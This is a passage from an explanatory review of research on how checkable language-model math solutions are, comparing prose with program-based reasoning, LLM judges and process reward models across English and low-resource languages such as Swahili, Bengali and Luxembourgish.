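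Still, solution length doesn't fully explain the differences in score. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-8B wrote solutions of similar length on MATH, but Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 60.0% and Qwen3-8B 43.0%. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B also have the same number of parameters, 32 billion, and both build on Qwen models. Their MATH solutions both averaged about 1,300 tokens, yet QwQ scored 52.8% and the DeepSeek model 40.6%. The obvious remaining difference between these two is how their developers trained them.

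DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B was trained on outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but its transfer utility was 11 to 16 points lower on every test. Its solutions were also shorter, so the gap could come from the shorter explanations, the smaller model's weaker reasoning, or both.

Transfer utility can also be high because a solution states its answer early and then spends a long time confirming it, which lets a weak model copy the answer. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by counting only the part of each solution before the answer first appeared. Most of the ranking held, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. OpenReasoning-32B came first on all three tests, so its high scores do not depend on weak models copying a stated answer.

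They also calculated how evenly a weak model's first successes were spread through the solutions, to penalize writers that reveal everything in one place. But this second score fell as length increased (correlation −0.91), so it adds little information about the steps themselves.

Adding a process reward model to training might not make the steps more usable. Scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had almost no correlation with transfer utility (0.02 over all solutions and −0.05 over problems that every model had solved). A step can be correct and earn a high score without helping a weaker model take the next one. Roytburg and colleagues suggest rewarding models directly for steps that a weaker model can use. They have not tested this, and they caution that raising transfer utility might not make errors easier to detect.

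The effect of reinforcement learning remains unclear. All twelve models had some training in reasoning, and their developers used different data and methods. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the length of its solutions held constant. Training on code is another complication. It evidently determines whether a weak model reasons better in programs than in prose, but it had mixed effects on the models used as checkers in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

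These studies also leave open whether the advantage of checking programs rather than prose grows or shrinks with model size. Gao and colleagues compared the two forms across several models, but they measured only correct answers and did not know the models' sizes. Ramírez and Alvarez examined the translations themselves, but only for small models and with very little room for prose. Roytburg and colleagues tested actual checkers across a wide range of sizes, but every solution was in prose.

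A direct test would compare several sizes of one model family with the same training. Each model would write prose and programs of similar length for the same problems, and the same checkers would look for the same grounding and inference errors in both. A larger model might write clearer variable names and more useful assertions, or it might compress the bottle problem into `print((12*8-5)*3)`, which runs without error but gives a reader very little to compare with the question.

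## Whether the advantage of programs holds in low-resource languages

The main reason to expect programs to help in languages with little training data is that running a program doesn't depend on the language of the question. The line `print((12*8-5)*3)` is the same whether a shopkeeper asks about her bottles in English or in Swahili. But the model has to understand the Swahili question before it can write the program, and a shopkeeper who reads only Swahili may be unable to check any of that line.

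### Prompting with programs in other languages

In *Empowering Multi-step Reasoning across Languages via Program-Aided Language Models*, Ranaldi, Pucci and colleagues (2024) tested a two-stage method called *Cross-PAL*. In the first stage, the model sees two worked examples with program-like solutions, written in the language of the new question, and plans a solution to that question in English. In the second stage, it acts as a programmer and states the final answer in the language of the question.

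On MGSM, GPT-3.5 averaged 79.3% with Cross-PAL and 70.6% with cross-lingual prompting, an earlier two-stage method that reasons in prose. The gain averaged 12.5 points in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and 5.3 points in the six better-resourced languages. In Telugu, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 59.8%.

The worked examples may account for part of this gain. Without them, Cross-PAL averaged 67.7%, below CLP's average. With three smaller models, Cross-PAL was only 1.6 to 2.7 points ahead of CLP.

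Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) compared prose and programs more directly in *When natural language is not enough*. They gave models worked examples in the language of the question, with solutions written as either prose or programs. For GPT-3.5, programs added 2.8 points on average in the four low-resource languages and 0.7 in the others. GPT-4's gain in the low-resource languages came almost entirely from Telugu, where accuracy rose from 25.4% to 41.2%. In Bengali, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.0%. Across all their models, Ranaldi and colleagues report average gains of about 2.1 points in low-resource languages and 1.8 in high-resource ones, a difference smaller than the effect of a single MGSM problem on accuracy.

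In both studies, a script took the answer from the model's closing statement rather than from a run of the program, so these gains don't come from an interpreter. In one example from the 2025 study, Kylar buys 16 glasses. The first costs $5 and, in the German version, each further glass costs 60% of that. GPT-4 wrote a program that would return 50, which is correct for the German question, but ended its response with "The answer is 16". This is the mistranslated question that Peter and colleagues found. In the English original, only every second glass is cheaper, so the right answer is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64.

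A worked example printed in both papers has a similar mismatch. Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The code subtracts 12 from 20, which gives 8, but the stated answer is 11. The two studies can show whether writing a plan as code helps a model answer, as in Gao and colleagues' test without an interpreter, but not how much running the code would help in Bengali or Swahili.

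### Training on programs

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues did run the programs. They trained four models on GSM8K's English problems, paired with either prose solutions or programs, and tested them on MGSM in ten languages. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, wrote the training programs using GSM8K's prose solutions as a guide, and 96.1% of the programs gave the right answer.

Programs were more accurate than prose in 39 of the 40 comparisons. The exception was Swahili with Llama2-13B, where the difference in accuracy amounted to less than one problem. The table shows accuracy with prose first, then with programs.

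| Model | English (%) | Thai (%) | Swahili (%) | Bengali (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 43.6 → 58.0 | 4.8 → 7.6 | 2.0 → 5.6 | 5.6 → 12.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 43.2 → 58.8 | 16.4 → 26.8 | 3.2 → 4.4 | 9.2 → 11.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 47.4 → 64.0 | 7.2 → 13.9 | 7.4 → 7.2 | 6.8 → 13.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.8 → 68.4 | 39.6 → 43.6 | 28.0 → 34.8 | 39.6 → 46.0 |

Whether the advantage of programs shrinks in low-resource languages depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. With programs, Llama2-7B's accuracy more than doubled in Bengali and rose by only a third in English, but it gained only 16 correct answers out of 250 in Bengali, compared with 36 in English. The absolute gain matters more to someone who wants usable answers, and Llama2-7B still got 88% of the Bengali problems wrong.

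Llama3-8B solved over a quarter of the Swahili problems in prose, and programs added 6.8 points in Swahili and 5.6 in English. The advantage therefore seems to hold in low-resource languages once a model understands the language reasonably well. CodeLlama's results fit this explanation. Its extra training on code raised accuracy with programs in Thai to 26.8%, compared with 7.6% for Llama2-7B, but it did slightly worse than Llama2-7B in Swahili and Bengali.

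Training in the target language made a much larger difference than the choice between prose and programs. When Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on questions and solutions in all ten languages, its accuracy in Swahili rose from 2.0% to 34.4% with prose and from 5.6% to 37.6% with programs. After this training, programs were still ahead in 39 of the 40 comparisons and tied in the other.

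The advantage of programs was less consistent when the training questions stayed in English and only the prose solutions or the program comments were in other languages. Prose then did better in six of 40 comparisons, four of them in Thai, Swahili or Bengali, possibly because a prose solution contains far more text in the other language than a few comments do.

These results cast doubt on some of the figures for small models in Ranaldi and colleagues' 2025 comparison. That paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, without extra training, correctly answered 48.8% of the Swahili problems with prose reasoning and 42.0% with no reasoning. In the table above, Llama2-7B got 2.0% in Swahili after training on similar problems in English. Different prompts are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

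### A newer model in Luxembourgish

Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani, in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, compared prose and programs using Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 32 billion parameters. They machine-translated three English test sets into German, French and Luxembourgish, a low-resource language, with light corrections. The model answered each question five times, and they scored the most frequent answer. The table again shows accuracy with prose and then with programs.

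| Test | English (%) | German (%) | French (%) | Luxembourgish (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 87.5 → 69.3 | 71.2 → 70.3 | 69.1 → 68.5 | 51.5 → 44.7 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 87.0 → 66.2 | 76.9 → 73.9 | 74.9 → 71.9 | 68.6 → 64.6 |
| CollegeMath (textbook mathematics) | 38.2 → 56.6 | 40.0 → 48.7 | 39.9 → 51.9 | 35.6 → 42.1 |

Which form worked better depended on the difficulty of the problems. On the two sets of word problems, prose was better in every language. Programs were better on the harder college problems, but their advantage was smallest in the low-resource language, Luxembourgish, at 6.5 points, compared with 18.4 in English.

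The English results for programs are oddly lower than the German ones on both sets of word problems. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani describe a "stable" order of languages with English first, but these results don't follow it. They note that the model sometimes ignored the instruction to write Python or made syntax errors, and that they counted such failures as wrong answers. Other programs had no print statement or calculated an intermediate quantity instead of the final answer. In the bottle problem, such a program would return 91 bottles instead of $273.

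Without counts of each kind of failure, we can't tell how much of the programs' disadvantage came from errors a user would notice at once. Luxembourgish is also closely related to German, so these results may not hold for Swahili or Telugu.

### Programs that run but misread the question

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues report that 3.08% of Llama2-7B's programs did not compile. When the model was trained only in English, an average of 68.4% of its answers across the ten languages were wrong. If that failure rate applies to the same runs, compile errors would have revealed fewer than one in 20 of the wrong answers. Some other programs may have crashed while running, but most of the wrong ones must have returned a number.

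They describe typical mistakes as small ones, such as a wrong arithmetic expression or a count attached to the wrong thing. They don't say how many programs in each language were wrong because the model misread the question. But the 250 MGSM problems are the same in English and Bengali apart from translation errors, and the same model writes Python for both. Its programs gave the right answer to 58.0% of the English problems and 12.0% of the Bengali ones. Since the mathematics is the same, this strongly suggests that most of the drop comes from trouble understanding Bengali.

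The interpreter can't detect when a model has misread the question, so a program that runs without error is much weaker evidence of a correct answer in Bengali than in English, and hardly any evidence at Llama2-7B's level of accuracy.

A wrong program may also look almost right. In the bottle problem, `12*8-5` and `12*(8-5)` differ only by a pair of brackets, but one is correct and the other is a misreading. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues tried CodeBERT-Score, an automatic measure that compares the meaning of two pieces of code. Scores for the different training methods varied by only about one point, even where answer accuracy differed widely.

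### What the code-quality score measures

They therefore used another measure, the *ICE-Score*, in which a language model reads a program and rates it from 0 (incorrect or incomplete) to 4 (fully correct). The judge was Llama 3.1 405B, which had also written the training programs. The table shows its average ratings for Llama2-7B after training on English programs without comments. The last row shows what the average would be if every program with a right answer scored 4 and every other program 0.

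| | English | Japanese | Thai | Bengali | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers (%) | 58.0 | 32.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Quality score | 2.49 | 1.62 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Score from answers alone | 2.32 | 1.31 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The last two rows are close, so on average the quality score adds little to what the answers already show. The fall from 2.49 in English to 0.49 in Bengali means far fewer of the Bengali programs were right. The judge didn't rate whether a person could follow the code or find the faulty line, so the fall doesn't show that each program was harder to check.

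The score separated programs with right answers from those with wrong answers well. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a program with a right answer scores higher than one with a wrong answer, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.94 for models trained only in English and 0.96 for models trained in all ten languages.

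If these figures combine all the languages, as they appear to, they may overstate how well the judge separates correct programs from incorrect ones within one language. A judge could do better than chance by rating every English program above every Swahili one, since most of the Swahili programs are wrong. Ranking programs by language alone would give an AUC of about 0.71, calculated from Llama2-7B's accuracy in each language. The judge's AUC of 0.94 is much higher, so it was clearly responding to more than the language, but that figure can't be taken as its performance in Bengali.

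Even if a judge were equally good in every language, its top score would be less reliable in a language where the model often fails. After English-only training, 87.3% of programs with right answers received the top score, as did 1.5% of those with wrong answers. If these rates held in every language and a user accepted only programs with the top score, about one in 80 of Llama2-7B's accepted English programs would be wrong, compared with about one in nine of its accepted Bengali programs.

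The published scores also contain some errors. Llama2-13B's row for training without comments is identical to Llama2-7B's in all ten languages, although the two models differed in accuracy. CodeLlama's average for this training is given as 2.02 in one place and 1.68 in another, and only 1.68 matches its scores for the individual languages.

### Using the score to choose an answer

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also used the quality score to choose an answer from 40 programs for each question. They averaged the scores of the programs that returned each answer and took the answer with the highest average, rather than using an ordinary vote. In an invented example, 25 of the 40 programs are based on a misreading of the bottle problem and return 108, with an average score of 0.5. Ten return 273, with an average of 3.6. The answer would be 108 by ordinary vote but 273 by average score.

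| Llama2-7B, trained in English only | English (%) | Bengali (%) | All ten languages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program | 58.0 | 12.0 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary vote among 40 | 65.2 | 15.2 | 39.2 |
| Highest average score among 40 | 76.8 | 33.6 | 56.6 |

An ordinary vote helped little in Bengali, presumably because the model tended to misread a question the same way each time. At least a third of the Bengali problems must have had a correct answer among their 40 candidates, since the method can choose only from those. The small model could sometimes write the right program but had no way to identify it.

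The judge may have picked it out by solving the problem itself. Given only two worked examples, Llama 3.1 405B wrote programs with the right answer for 94.5% of the GSM8K problems in English. A model that strong could work out $273 on its own and give high scores to programs that agree. The comparison has no baseline in which the large model answers the problems alone, so it can't show how much accuracy came from checking the steps and how much from having a better model solve the problem.

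Checking also took much longer than training: judging 40 programs per question in all the languages took 32 hours, while training Llama2-7B in English took about an hour on four similar processors. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may depend on which model serves as the judge. A school or shop that could run only the small model wouldn't get the gain.

### Comments in the code

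The programs used for training had comments in English, comments translated into the language of the question, or no comments. The table shows average accuracy over the ten languages.

| Training questions | Comments | Llama2-7B (%) | CodeLlama-7B (%) | Llama2-13B (%) | Llama3-8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 30.0 | 36.6 | 37.4 | 40.6 |
| English | None | 31.6 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 53.5 |
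| Ten languages | English | 37.7 | 40.5 | 45.1 | 31.6 |
| Ten languages | None | 40.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 56.5 |
| Ten languages | Translated | 44.6 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 62.6 |

When the training questions were all in English, leaving out comments raised every model's average accuracy. But little of the three older models' gain came from low-resource languages. Removing comments changed accuracy in Swahili by less than a point, and CodeLlama did worse without them in Thai, Swahili and Bengali.

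Llama3-8B's much larger gain may have a technical cause. In English, its accuracy was 46.4% with comments and 68.4% without, but the judge gave the two sets of programs almost the same quality score, 2.74 and 2.75. The lower accuracy with comments may therefore have come from problems in running the programs or extracting the answers. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues report that this model often left out the line that begins the function and was unusually sensitive to training settings and prompt format.

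When the training questions were in all ten languages, translated comments gave the best average for all four models. The paper suggests that the comments help the model connect the words of the question with the code.

Comments matter even more to a reader who doesn't know English. In Ranaldi and colleagues' Cross-PAL prompt, a German question has a program with German comments but English variable names, such as `jason_lollipops_left`. A Swahili version of the bottle program might look like this:

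```python
# Kreti 12 za chupa 8. Chupa 5 zinavunjika kwa jumla.
unbroken = 12 * (8 - 5)
revenue = unbroken * 3
```

The comment means "12 crates of 8 bottles. 5 bottles break in all." It matches the question, but the code subtracts five bottles from each crate and produces $108. A shopkeeper who reads only the comment would approve the program. If she can't read the English names in the code, she is unlikely to notice the mistake unless she works through the brackets.

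If developers train only in English, the results favour removing the comments, which may be the only part of the program that a reader who doesn't know code can understand. If they train in all the languages, keeping comments in the reader's language can both improve accuracy and help the reader. But the translated comments in these experiments came from a fairly small translation model, and the tests measured only how the comments affected answers and code quality. They don't show whether the comments a model writes in Bengali are accurate or match the code beneath them.

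### English steps for a Swahili question

A prose solution avoids the problem of unfamiliar code, but it may also be in the wrong language. In their 2025 comparison, Ranaldi and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt, both with examples in the language of the question. One led the model to reason in that language, and the other instructed it to reason in English. The table shows average accuracy for Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, calculated from their results.

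| Model | Prose, question's language (%) | Programs, question's language (%) | Prose, English (%) | Programs, English (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.7 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 66.5 | 66.7 |

Switching prose reasoning from the question's language to English raised accuracy by 13 to 14 points. Switching from prose to programs while staying in the question's language raised accuracy by about 3 points. For GPT-4, programs had almost no advantage over prose when both were in English.

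When GPT-4 reasoned in prose, using the user's language instead of English lowered its accuracy by about 3 points in Swahili, 17 in Bengali and 32 in Telugu. A Swahili speaker might reasonably accept a loss of 3 points in exchange for steps she can read. In Telugu, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 25.4%, so a reader would have to find errors in about three out of four solutions.

Models don't always respond in the language of the prompt and its examples. When these were in Swahili, GPT-4 responded mainly in Swahili only 54.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% for Bengali and 88.2% for German. For low-resource languages, most of the other responses were in English, and Ranaldi and colleagues report that responses in a different language from the question tended to be more accurate. Someone who reads Swahili but not English may therefore be unable to read the solutions that are more likely to be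 correct.

The accuracy figures behind this comparison are inconsistent, however. When GPT-4 answered Swahili questions in Swahili, it was reportedly correct 46% of the time. Even if all its responses in other languages had been correct, its overall accuracy on Swahili questions would have been only about 70%, but the reported figure is 77.2%. The two results must come from different runs or contain an error. The tendency to switch to English is therefore better supported than the exact difference in accuracy.

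A user could have the English steps translated into Swahili to make them readable, but the translation could turn "five bottles in all" into "five bottles in each crate", or the reverse. The reverse is worse for a checker because it would make a faulty English solution look correct in Swahili. The translated steps would be legible on Emmons and colleagues' scale, which requires text that the user can read, even if they no longer matched the original reasoning.

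### Symbols shared across languages

Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Multilingual Reasoning via Self-training*, tried to make the reasoning depend less on any language. In their format, *Step-wise Abstractive Thought* (SWATH), the model first writes the facts in a problem as symbols and equations, then solves the equations with short explanations in the language of the question. The model does the arithmetic itself, without an outside solver.

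In their example, 200 students each have one hobby. Fifty like reading and 29 like cricket, while the rest like dancing or baking. The number who like baking is two less than twice the number who like cricket. The model writes:

```text
S = 200
R = 50
C = 29
B = 2C - 2
R + C + D + B = S
```

Solving these equations gives B = 56 and D = 65, so 65 students like dancing. The equations are the same for the English, Spanish and Chinese versions of the question.

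GPT-4o scored 84.2% on MGSM with SWATH and 73.5% with ordinary chain of thought. With SWATH, the questions it answered correctly in other languages also overlapped more with those it answered correctly in English. Three smaller models gained little or nothing from the instructions alone. They improved substantially after training on GPT-4o's examples and then on their own successful solutions, with Llama3-8B rising from 58.2% to 74.0%.

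Ranaldi and Pucci claim that this makes the models' output more verifiable. But their main results measure accuracy and consistency, not whether a person or model could find an error. During training, the system kept solutions that had the right answer and the expected structure, which doesn't guarantee that every equation was right.

A shared format could still help with checking. Suppose a user asks the bottle question in English and Swahili. If the English version contains `L = 12*8 - 5` and the Swahili version contains `L = 12*(8 - 5)`, software could flag the difference by comparing only the code. This would catch a misreading that occurs only in Swahili, but it would miss a mistake that occurs in both languages. A translation error in one of the questions could also cause a false alarm.

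The symbols also depend on English, since R, C, D and B are the first letters of "read", "cricket", "dance" and "bake". In Spanish, dancing is *bailar* and baking is *hornear*, so a Spanish reader could easily take B for dancing. She would then think that 56 students like dancing and might reject the correct answer of 65. A list of what each letter stands for, in the reader's language, would solve this, but someone would have to check that the list matched the equations.

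### Checkers who read the language

Among these five studies, the 405B judge is the closest thing to a multilingual step checker. It gave each program a single score and did not name the faulty line, so its results don't measure how well it locates errors. Process reward models score every step, but their results don't measure this in other languages either, because PRM800K and ProcessBench use English problems from sets such as MATH and GSM8K. A checker that reliably catches "five per crate" in an English sentence may miss the same mistake in Bengali, for the same reason that the solver made it.

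None of the five studies asked speakers of a low-resource language to find errors. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani recommend prose for teaching arithmetic partly because learners can follow its steps, but they did not test this on learners or teachers. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with American students can't show how well speakers of a low-resource language would find errors, because a Swahili speaker may have to choose between weak reasoning in Swahili, better reasoning in English, and a program with English names.

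A useful experiment would give Swahili speakers the same faulty solutions in each of these forms and record which errors they caught, which steps they identified as wrong, and their false alarms. It would need to include people with different levels of English, because a bilingual accountant might do best with the English prose, while a shopkeeper who speaks only Swahili might do better with a list of the quantities the model took from her question (12 crates, 8 bottles per crate, 5 broken in all).

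The models in these studies are also well behind the current frontier, and the newest is Qwen3-32B. Stronger models may understand Swahili or Bengali much better. They would then misread fewer questions, and a successful run would be more informative. The remaining errors wouldn't necessarily be easier to find. A shopkeeper who can't read the steps would still have to trust the answer, and if errors were rare, she would have less reason to ask someone else to check.
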